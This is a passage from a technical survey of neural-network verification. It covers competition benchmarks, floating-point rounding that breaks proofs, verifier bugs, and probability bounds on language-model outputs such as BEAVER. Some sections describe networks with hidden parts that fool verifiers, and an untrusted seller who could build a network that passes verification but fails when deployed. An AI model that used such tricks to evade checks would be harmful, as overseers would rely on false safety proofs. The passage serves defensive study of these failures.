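These counts can't be used to rank the tools, because each tool has results for a different selection of benchmarks. CORA's proof for balancing a pole on a cart covers a smaller set of starting states, with each range cut to 40% of its original width. immrax's table lists its attitude-control result as a violation, but its description lists the benchmark as verified.

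All four tools verified the adaptive cruise control benchmark, the slowest in about three seconds. In the benchmark, a car is following another at a speed of about 30 when the leading car suddenly brakes. The tools proved that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The controller receives the exact distance and speeds, so the proofs don't cover camera or radar errors.

The tools differed widely on the quadrotor benchmark. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the aircraft reaches its target height and stays there. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and split the starting states into 1,024 sets. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide as the originals.

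Training for robustness makes verification easier here too. In a navigation task where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states. CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 640 sets for the ordinary controller and 25 for the one trained on sets.

The results also depend on how often the controller updates. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. Three tools proved that this system meets its specification. Another tool, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and it found a violation. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems.

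No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark for all its starting states. The spacecraft's motion is fairly simple, but its speed limit depends on its distance to the other spacecraft, which makes the specification nonlinear. JuliaReach proved the specification after halving the range of starting speeds.

The organisers reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025. JuliaReach became considerably faster, but the set of solved cases hardly changed. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and none takes images as input. Proofs about control loops therefore cover much smaller networks than the largest proofs about single images do.

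### Industrial networks and regulators

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed three networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take sensor readings over time as input. Airlines could use the estimates to replace parts only when necessary, and pilots could see the estimates during flight.

The company wrote three kinds of property for these networks:

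- Robustness properties change between 2 and 16 readings by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity properties shift readings in one direction by 5% to 20% and restrict how the estimate may respond.
- If-then properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings lie within given ranges.

An engineer can judge whether an if-then property makes sense, as with the ACAS Xu properties, because every input is a physical measurement.

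Collins Aerospace describes the benchmark as a realistic use case for future avionics. It argues that checking a network's correctness and robustness is crucial for showing that the network has no unintended functions. In support, it cites *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a report it published with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in April 2023.

A second Collins Aerospace benchmark has inputs closer in size to real camera images. Its network takes about 1.2 million input values, which would fit a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists six instances for this benchmark, with a total time limit of six hours.

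None of the networks below is described by its developers as being in service.

| Network | Intended use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft | Prototype |
| VerticalCAS | Advice to climb or descend | Stand-in |
| Taxiing controller | Steering on the runway | Stand-in with 128-pixel images |
| Runway classifier | Advice to a pilot on approach | Prototype for a case study |
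| Remaining-life networks | Aircraft maintenance | Stand-in for future avionics |
| Traffic-sign networks | Recognising road signs | Stand-in |
| Cruise control and emergency braking | Keeping a safe distance | Stand-ins |
| MetaRoom networks | Recognising objects for indoor robots | Stand-in |

Durand and colleagues cite two 2024 documents from aviation regulators, the US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety assurance and EASA's concept paper on "level 1 & 2" machine-learning applications. They chose the runway classifier because the regulators favour starting with uses where an error has limited consequences. The network informs the pilot, who still decides whether to land. Neither document is a certification rule, and neither makes a local robustness proof sufficient for approval. The developers of the road-vehicle benchmarks don't link them to any approval process.

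## The verified model and the program that runs

Nearly all proofs about neural networks use a simplified model of the network, in which inputs, weights and sums are exact real numbers. The program that runs in a car or an aircraft rounds after almost every operation, adds numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, and may store them with fewer digits than the verifier does. The verifier is also a program, with its own rounding errors and bugs.

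### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and the 64-bit format has 53, or about sixteen.

Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Let a = 1, b = 16,777,216 (which is 2²⁴) and c = −16,777,216. The exact value of a + b is 16,777,217, which needs 25 binary digits. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps only 24, so the computer rounds the sum to 16,777,216. Therefore (a + b) + c gives 0, while a + (b + c) gives 1.

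In most networks the differences are far smaller. A first-layer neuron in a fully connected MNIST network adds 784 products. A graphics card splits this sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the card, the software library and the number of images in the batch. A different order usually changes only the last few digits of the result, which affects the label only if the margin is almost zero.

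The two-input network shows how rounding can invalidate a proof. At ε = 0.66666665, the smallest margin around ⟨3, 4⟩ is 0.0000001, at the corner ⟨2.33333335, 4.66666665⟩, so exact arithmetic proves label 2. A 32-bit program can't store either coordinate of that corner exactly. It rounds them to about 2.33333325 and 4.66666651. The first stored value is exactly half the second, so both outputs become zero. The stored point lies just outside the square, so it counts as a counterexample only if the specification describes inputs before rounding.

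### Inputs that contradict a reported proof

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) gave what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic demonstration that rounding errors can be used to exploit verified networks. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to resist attacks and checked them with the complete verifier MIPVerify. They then ran the networks with five convolution implementations in the PyTorch library, two on CPUs and three on GPUs.

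Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network locally robust around it, so the worst input in the allowed set had a margin close to zero. They then made tiny random changes to that input, staying within the allowed set, and found images that the real program misclassified, although MIPVerify had reported that no such images existed. They had to search separately for each way of computing the convolution, because each one rounds differently.

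Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the experiment doesn't show how often rounding affects ordinary test images. It also doesn't separate rounding errors in the network from those in MIPVerify's solver.

### The exact output and the real output

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity separate these two sources in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program could produce.

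A verifier can have the first property without the second. In the example above, a verifier that computes a + (b + c) gets exactly 1, with no rounding. A program that computes a + b first outputs 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds. Using more digits in the verifier would not help, because 1 is already the exact answer.

The paper proves that interval bounds are practically sound if the program always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. This guarantee does not apply if the order is unknown or varies. The paper conjectures that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

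Eight verifiers were tested on altered versions of an MNIST classifier: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN ran in three configurations, so there were ten configurations in total. The altered networks contain hidden parts that react to the precision or order of the program's additions. They classify 98.11% of test digits correctly in some settings and 0.11% in others.

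The order tests used eight settings, covering every combination of two software libraries, a processor or a graphics card, and batches of one or ten images. Each verifier checked 100 test images.

| What the network reacts to | Settings in which it misbehaved | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | One of two | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest version to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
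| Order, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

No verifier passed all four tests. The precision result is the most worrying, because moving a network from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic is routine. The last row is weaker evidence, because none of the eight settings triggered the hidden behaviour, although other orders of addition would. In the easiest version, batch size alone could determine whether the behaviour appeared. With PyTorch on a graphics card, that network got nearly every digit wrong when it processed images one at a time, but worked normally with ten at a time.

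Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such hidden behaviour, because it depends on very large numbers that cancel each other out. If a network's owner trained it, the risk is mostly limited to inputs with margins close to zero. However, the paper cites 2025 work that produced misclassifications just by reordering the operations.

Jia and Rinard describe a buyer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted seller. The seller could build a network that passes verification in exact arithmetic but fails on the buyer's machine.

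### Tests with known answers

Verifiers can also be wrong because of ordinary programming mistakes. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark. No other tool could contradict it, because the benchmark's filter had removed the images on which an attack could succeed. The organisers later found the proofs unsound because of problems with an external solver, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues recount in *SoundnessBench* (2024).

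Comparing tools with each other can't catch this kind of mistake if only one tool gives an answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks with counterexamples that they had chosen in advance. For half of the images, they picked a random perturbation within ε and a wrong label that the network had to give there. The training loss has two parts:

- The first part rewards the network for giving the wrong label at the chosen point, but only up to a small margin. A larger margin makes the point easier for an attack to find.
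- The second part trains the network to resist attacks everywhere else. It uses attacks from several recent rounds of training, because training only on the newest ones tended to undo the resistance to earlier ones.

The benchmark's developers then ran a stronger attack and discarded every counterexample it found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Two of the benchmark's developers also work on α,β-CROWN.

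The other half of the images have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every specification is false. The 2025 competition version lacks this protection because its public description says every instance has a counterexample. A tool could avoid mistakes on that version by always returning "unknown".

The competition's rules weakened the test further by settling disagreements with counterexamples from the tools instead of known answers. A tool that falsely reported "proved" could therefore earn full points if no tool found the hidden counterexample. The organisers have listed using known answers as an idea for future years.

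The SAT ReLU benchmark, described earlier, includes both satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems with known answers, so a tool can't do well by always giving the same answer. It is also sensitive to rounding, because every variable must be exactly 0 or 1. A solver that returns 0.9999999 instead of 1 may have solved the logic problem correctly and still fail an exact check. But all the networks have a single hidden layer, so the benchmark can't reveal bugs in the handling of convolutions or attention.

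### Wrong answers in the competition

Kaulen and colleagues noticed in 2025 that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but not on another. They had not seen this in earlier competitions. They therefore scored the tools twice, first with an exact check of each counterexample and then with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

The next table gives the number of wrong answers in the regular track, including "violated" answers without a valid counterexample. The last column comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which had more tools and benchmarks. A dash means the tool did not take part.

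| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Total | 62 | 495 | 1,135 |

With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid in 2025. They contradicted 433 proofs that would otherwise have been accepted, so these proofs were counted as wrong answers. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound, accounts for 382 of the 433.

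Some of the 433 proofs may still be correct. If the smallest margin in the allowed set is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the specification is true, but a check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ effectively tests a stricter specification and accepts the point with that margin as a counterexample.

The organisers therefore changed the rules for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly within the stated limits, and fixed versions of the software compute the network's output. If this output violates the specification without any tolerance, the counterexample can overturn another tool's proof. If it violates the specification only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands. The organisers acknowledge that borderline results, though reproducible under these rules, still depend on the software.

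The 2026 total of wrong answers is weak evidence of how common false proofs are. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT's count of wrong answers rose to 94, even though the overviews for both years list the same version of its code. If the listed version is right, the increase came from the new benchmarks or the new checks. α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer and 3,164 correct ones, but a false proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample.

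### Rounding safely in the verifier

The simplest protection is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the bounds theoretically sound but may slow verification. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness when the tool runs on a CPU. In competition, PyRAT solved 43% of the CIFAR-100 instances in 2025 without a graphics card and 59.5% in 2026 with one. Other improvements made in between may explain part of the difference, so it is only a rough sign of how many fewer instances PyRAT would solve without a graphics card.

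Mixed-integer solvers are harder to protect from floating-point error. Jia and Rinard wrote in 2020 that exact or conservative solvers existed, but that they performed poorly and nobody had applied them to neural networks.

Practical soundness also requires covering other orders of addition. A verifier doesn't have to find the worst order, because numerical analysis provides a looser limit that holds for all of them. For a sum of n numbers,

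|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. In the example with a, b and c, the limit is about 4. The verifier would widen its answer from 1 to the range from −3 to 5, which includes the 0 that the program can output.

Interval bounds need two matrix multiplications per layer, and this limit would add a third, so the calculation would take about 50% longer. For a sum of 784 terms, the extra width is at most 0.005% of the sum of their absolute values, though later layers can magnify it. These are estimates from counting operations. The formula assumes that the program computes an ordinary sum. Winograd convolution, one of the methods Jia and Rinard tested, rearranges the multiplications and has larger errors, so it would need its own analysis.

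### Quantised networks

A quantised network stores its weights and values as small whole numbers, often with 8 bits. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits. A sum of 784 products, each of two numbers up to 127, is at most about 12.6 million, while a 32-bit whole number can hold about 2.1 billion. The program still rounds when it scales the total back to 8 bits, but it can use a fixed rule that the verifier can copy. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks as one way to avoid floating-point problems, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity also name fixed-point arithmetic as a way to achieve practical soundness.

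The verifier has to check the quantised network itself. Rounding weights to 8 bits can change each one by about 0.4% of the largest weight, far more than floating-point rounding does, so a proof for the original network doesn't apply to the quantised one.

Quantisation also makes verification harder in one respect. Rounding is a step function, and the simplest linear bounds on it are half a step above and below the original value, which adds a small error at every neuron. Splitting into cases helps less than with a ReLU, which has only two, because an 8-bit value has up to 256 levels.

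Extreme quantisation can also reduce accuracy. Among the competition's traffic-sign networks, the one with only binary parameters classifies 81.5% of German test signs correctly, while the two that also have some ordinary parameters reach 95.3% and 96.5%. The all-binary network also receives smaller images, which probably explains some of the gap.

### Proofs that another program can check

Unlike a counterexample, a "proved" answer normally gives users nothing to check, so they have to trust the verifier, which is a large and complicated program. A proof-producing verifier also records why each case is impossible, and a much simpler program can check these reasons.

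In the two-input network, β-CROWN closed the impossible case with β = 1, so the verifier only has to record that multiplier for this case. The checker can then recompute the bound with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found β.

Real proofs can be very large. β-CROWN needed about 208,000 branches on average for the CIFAR-10 network Base, even with its better splitting rule. If half of these were closed cases, and each stored an 8-byte number for each of 3,000 neurons, a single proof would take up about 2.5 gigabytes. Many of the numbers would be zero, so a format that left out the zeros could be much smaller.

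Zhou and colleagues note that the proof-producing method they discuss works with only one verifier. The NeuralSAT team has since published work on generating and checking proofs. In both 2025 and 2026, the competition's organisers described mandatory proofs for "proved" answers as a long-term goal.

Another approach is to prove that the verifying program itself is correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a formally verified robustness certifier.

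ACT, a 2026 competition entry, uses a test that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the values stay within the bounds that the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug even if the final answer is right. Each sample requires only one run of the network, but passing the test doesn't prove that the bounds are always correct.

### Checking the compiled program

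A checked proof applies only to the network in the file that the verifier received. Before deployment, a compiler may merge layers, choose another convolution method or lower the precision. Engineers can reduce the difference between the verified network and the deployed program by fixing the hardware, software versions, batch size and order of operations, and then verifying the network with the same arithmetic. The program will run somewhat slower if the fastest method adds numbers in a varying order, and engineers have to repeat the verification after any update that changes the arithmetic.

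Comparing the compiled program's outputs with those of the original network is easier. It takes two runs per test input and can catch a wrongly converted layer. But like all testing, it covers only the cases tried, and the altered MNIST networks show that the result can depend entirely on a setting nobody thought to vary.

A third option is to apply methods for verifying ordinary software to the program that runs the network. QNNVerifier, for example, uses SMT-based model checking, which searches for an execution that breaks a stated condition. The tool has to analyze individual machine operations, and VGG16 performs about 15 billion multiplications for one image.

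### What small networks can reveal

Small networks are useful for finding bugs in verifiers. Developers can build networks that contain planted counterexamples or encode problems with known answers, then rerun the tests after every change to the verifier. Experiments on MNIST networks were also enough to show that rounding can invalidate a proof.

Small image datasets give a poor idea of how large rounding errors can become. A neuron in the first fully connected layer of VGG16 adds 25,088 products, 32 times as many as one in the first layer of an MNIST network, so its worst-case error limit is 32 times as large relative to the sum of the products' absolute values. In 32-bit arithmetic, that limit is still only 0.15% of the sum. If the program kept its running total in a common 16-bit format, the limit would be about 12 times the sum, which is too large to be useful in a proof. Many chips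 avoid this by keeping the total in 32 bits, but a proof can rely on that only if the verifier's user specifies which chip will run the network.

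## What has been proved about language models

Researchers have proved that small classifiers give the right label across certain ranges of sentence embeddings. They have also computed guaranteed limits on how often a language model gives a forbidden answer to one exact prompt. None of these proofs covers every prompt a user might type.

### Why the image method does not carry over

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so researchers verify networks on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another network computes from a sentence.

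Most points in a box around an embedding match no sentence, and nobody can translate such a point back into words, because the embedding function has no inverse. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the embedding gap.

Sentences with different meanings can also have nearby embeddings. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that they like chatting to a human and asks whether the chatbot is one. The language model Vicuna rephrased this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, dropping the question about being human. If both embeddings lie in the same box, proving that the classifier gives the whole box one label also proves that it mislabels one of the two sentences.

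Casadio and colleagues found that choosing a smaller ε makes the boxes easier to verify, but the boxes then contain fewer sentences that the network hasn't seen. They also generated variants of a sentence with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around all their embeddings. These boxes were easier to verify than boxes with a fixed radius and contained more new sentences. The improvement came partly from their size and partly from their shape.

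Even these boxes are mostly empty space. If a box encloses only two sentences, and their embeddings differ in all 30 coordinates, then only two of its 2³⁰ corners (about a billion) are sentences. The smallest convex shape containing both would be the line segment between them, but computing such shapes for many sentences in many dimensions is infeasible. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the box to fit the sentences more closely.

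A language model's outputs also make verification harder. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are more than 10¹⁶⁵ possible 32-token answers. It usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. A specification then has to limit the probability of a harmful answer rather than require a particular output.

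There is also no agreed formula for "harmless" or "honest". Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Even for computer code, no program can decide in every case whether the code is secure.

### A verified sentence classifier

The safeNLP benchmark avoids most of these difficulties by verifying classifiers that only recognise a type of question. One of its two networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which some laws require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other detects medical questions, where bad advice could cause harm.

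The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into an embedding. The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two outputs, with about 4,200 parameters in total. The benchmark's developers changed characters and words in each sentence, had Vicuna rephrase it, and drew the smallest box around the embeddings of all its variants. The specification requires every point in this box to get the same label as the original sentence.

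In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 instances. Kaulen and colleagues report 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples, so 60% of the boxes contained a counterexample even though the developers had trained the networks against attacks inside such boxes. These counterexamples may not match any sentence, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how many questions have a wording that fools the classifier.

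Many of the counterexamples also seem to be borderline. Under the exact check of counterexamples, the organisers credited the sampling tool SobolBox with 795 proofs on the same benchmark. These proofs and α,β-CROWN's 647 counterexamples overlap on at least 362 instances, which counted as both proved and violated. The outputs for the two labels were probably almost equal at these points, so rounding determined whether the specification was violated.

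The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT. If Sentence-BERT places a new wording of the question outside the box, the guarantee doesn't apply to that wording. The benchmark's developers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. A chatbot could give a fixed reply whenever the classifier detects a question about being human. The language model would then not decide how to answer those questions, but the chatbot could still claim to be human in any conversation where the classifier detected nothing.

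### How BEAVER bounds a model's answers

Unlike an image verifier, BEAVER fixes a single input, the prompt, and considers many possible answers. It needs an oracle, which is any program that reads a complete answer, gives the same verdict every time, and either passes or fails the answer. BEAVER then bounds the probability of a passing answer:

P = Σ μ(s), over all complete answers s that pass.

Here μ(s) is the probability that the model writes s, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

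BEAVER stores partial answers in a tree and always takes the most probable unresolved answer next. If that answer is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it is complete, the oracle checks it. At any moment, the total probability of the answers that have passed is a lower bound on P, and one minus the total probability of the answers that have failed is an upper bound. The search stops when no unresolved answer has a probability above a chosen tolerance. This is branch and bound on answers instead of neurons, and it doesn't require bounding anything inside the network.

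Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is asked to list files and answers with a command. An answer fails if it contains "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the path of a password file. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER resolves four complete answers.

| Answer | Probability | Oracle | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | Passes | 0.30 | 1.00 |
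| ls | 0.18 | Passes | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | Passes | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Fails | 0.58 | 0.91 |

This takes eight runs of the model. The remaining probability of 0.33 is spread over answers that each have less than 0.08. An answer that already contains "rm" or "chmod" will fail however it continues, so BEAVER can reject it at once, which lowers the upper bound to 0.83 and saves three runs.

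No search order reaches a given tolerance in fewer runs than BEAVER's. Adding a token can't raise an answer's probability, so any method of this kind has to expand every partial answer whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. At a tolerance of 0.001, fewer than 1,000 partial answers of any given length can be above it, so 32-token answers need fewer than 32,000 runs.

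However, small probabilities can add up. If a model can refuse a request in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.00009, refusals make up 90% of its answers, but no single refusal reaches a tolerance of 0.001. Proving that a model usually refuses can therefore be harder than proving that it often gives one particular bad answer.

### How tight the bounds are

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with published weights and between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and every prompt combined a request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. The oracles were:

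- for privacy, a search for any of 3,294 email addresses from the published emails of the company Enron, in answers of up to 16 tokens
- for code, a set of rules that match insecure patterns in C and C++, in answers of up to 32 tokens
- for toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify, which fails an answer of up to 32 tokens if its score reaches 0.5 at any point.

A prompt counts as safe if passing answers have at least 90% of the probability, and as risky if they have less. It is left open if the bounds don't settle which it is. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

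| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity | Average bounds on P, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 0.684 to 0.908 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 0.031 to 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 0.004 to 0.394 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 0.566 to 0.786 |
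| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 0.022 to 0.237 |

The bounds are tightest for email addresses, which are short and can vary little. Their average gap is at most 0.043, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for toxicity. On code, between 40% and 54% of the prompts remained undecided.

Model size hardly matters, because BEAVER only has to run the network, which works at any size that fits on the available hardware. The largest model had the fewest open prompts on code. The amount of computation depends on how long and how varied the answers are. A code prompt took 1,139 runs on average and about two minutes, while a privacy prompt took 19 runs. Wadhwa and colleagues name longer answers as the main obstacle, since the number of possible answers grows quickly with length.

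The table's standard for "safe" is weak, because a model that gives a forbidden answer one time in ten still meets it. A much stricter threshold would need different settings, because BEAVER discards unlikely tokens to save time. On average, this removed 2.4% of the probability on code and 1.8% on toxicity. BEAVER counts the discarded share as possibly passing, so the upper bound stays sound, but the lower bound can't rise above the share that remains, about 98%.

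BEAVER found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. That method draws random answers and adds up the exact probabilities of each distinct answer. An ordinary statistical estimate, based on the share of sampled answers that are toxic, would be a stronger baseline. If 30 of 100 sampled answers are toxic, the standard 95% confidence interval is 21% to 40%, which is enough to call the prompt risky. For 32-token answers, this takes at most 3,200 runs of the model, somewhat more than BEAVER's limit of 2,500. BEAVER's real advantage is that its bounds are certain rather than probable.

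Wadhwa and colleagues also stress that sampling misses rare answers. BEAVER includes the probability of these answers in the gap between its bounds, but it checks the most likely answers first, so it usually doesn't determine whether the rarest ones are harmful.

Each result holds for one exact prompt, and changing a single word requires a new calculation. To extend the results to more prompts, the team drew its 300 prompts at random from collections of 4,096 to 10,000 and combined BEAVER's results with a confidence interval. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for every model. The team had generated these collections from known jailbreaks, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users' prompts are risky.

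The same method can check whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning. The team looked at two models that write out their reasoning before answering, in cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the oracle. BEAVER showed that the answer was still risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases the team inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. Someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the problem, but the models hadn't necessarily changed their plan.

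The guarantees also apply only when the model samples tokens from its unmodified probabilities, so a developer who changes the sampling method needs new bounds. BEAVER requires access to the next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's servers.

### Model checking of short texts

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) computed similar probabilities a few months earlier in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. Their tool, LLMChecker, turns text generation into a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to the next. Each state is a piece of text and a score, such as a count of male and female words. A standard program called Storm then calculates, for example, the probability that a text with more male than female words ever appears.

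To keep the chain small, LLMChecker follows only the most likely tokens at each step. It selects them in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k, then groups all other tokens into a single end state.

| Start of the text | What the query measures | Model | New tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | More male words | Mistral-7B | 5 | 3.65% |
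| "The player won because" | More female words | Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.30% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Close match to the novel | Gemma-2B | 5 | 6% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Close match to the novel | Gemma-7B | 5 | 33% |
| "The exam was" | Clearly positive text | Gemma-7B | 4 | 10% |
| "The exam was" | Clearly positive text | Llama-2-7b | 4 | 1% |

These numbers are exact for the reduced chain but not for the model. The queries about the player used α = 0.8. If each of the five steps keeps only 80% of the probability, the chain covers 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability of what the model might write, and less if the limit k takes effect before a step reaches 80%. The 3.65% is therefore a lower bound, and a result of zero wouldn't prove that the model can't write biased text. BEAVER handles this better because it adds the probability it discards to the upper bound.

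LLMChecker also takes much longer. The Mistral query for male words produced a chain with 255,085 states and took over 13 hours for five tokens. Gross and colleagues also replaced "player" in the prompt with other words, and found that male-biased text was considerably more likely with "athlete" and "champ" than with "contestant" and "jock".

### Proofs based on how a network works

BEAVER and LLMChecker treat the model as a black box. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) instead uses knowledge of a network's internal workings to shorten a proof of a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs. Its networks are transformers with one attention layer, trained to output the largest of a few numbers.

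The simplest proof runs the network on every input. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and each additional number multiplies the work by 64. Knowing how the network finds the answer makes a shorter proof possible. These networks attend more to larger numbers, then copy the number that gets the most attention. Much of the proof can therefore compare numbers in pairs, of which there are only 4,096, and bound the effect of the remaining numbers.

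The paper reports tests of 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that remained unexplained. Each resulting error may be small, but a short proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst way, much as interval bounds do. A large language model has many more layers in which such errors can accumulate, and its task can't be specified as simply as the one these networks were trained on, "output the largest number".

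### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and co-authors, argues that advanced AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees because testing alone is too weak if one failure could be catastrophic. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

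Critics object mainly to the world model and the specification. In the aircraft benchmarks described earlier, a few equations of motion were enough to define a dangerous state. A chatbot's effects depend on what people do with its answers, and no comparable equations describe this. For example, the same medical advice may help one reader and harm another.

Supporters can reply that a guarantee can be partial. It can put a limit on a probability, or apply only to a narrow system whose surroundings are well understood. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that AI could find the proofs and people could check them with much simpler programs.

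The results on language models partly support both sides. Better proof search would help BEAVER with longer answers, but it would not help with safeNLP, where α,β-CROWN already decides every instance. The weak point there is whether a box of embeddings captures the meaning of a question.

Wadhwa and colleagues answer the objection about specifications by pointing out that benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, rely on the same oracles. If the oracles are unreliable, they argue, so is all benchmarking. This is a fair reply for automated tests, but human testers can notice a harm that nobody wrote a rule for. A proof about Detoxify's scores covers only what Detoxify detects.

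### Evidence about models in use

Wadhwa and colleagues list benchmarks, red-teaming, adversarial attacks and estimates from sampled answers as the current ways to evaluate language models. Developers can also filter a model's inputs and outputs after release, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filters. BEAVER is meant to add a check before release, and companies with closed models could run it themselves. It would cover only a small part of what these models do, because an assistant's answer may run to thousands of tokens, while the longest in these experiments had 32.
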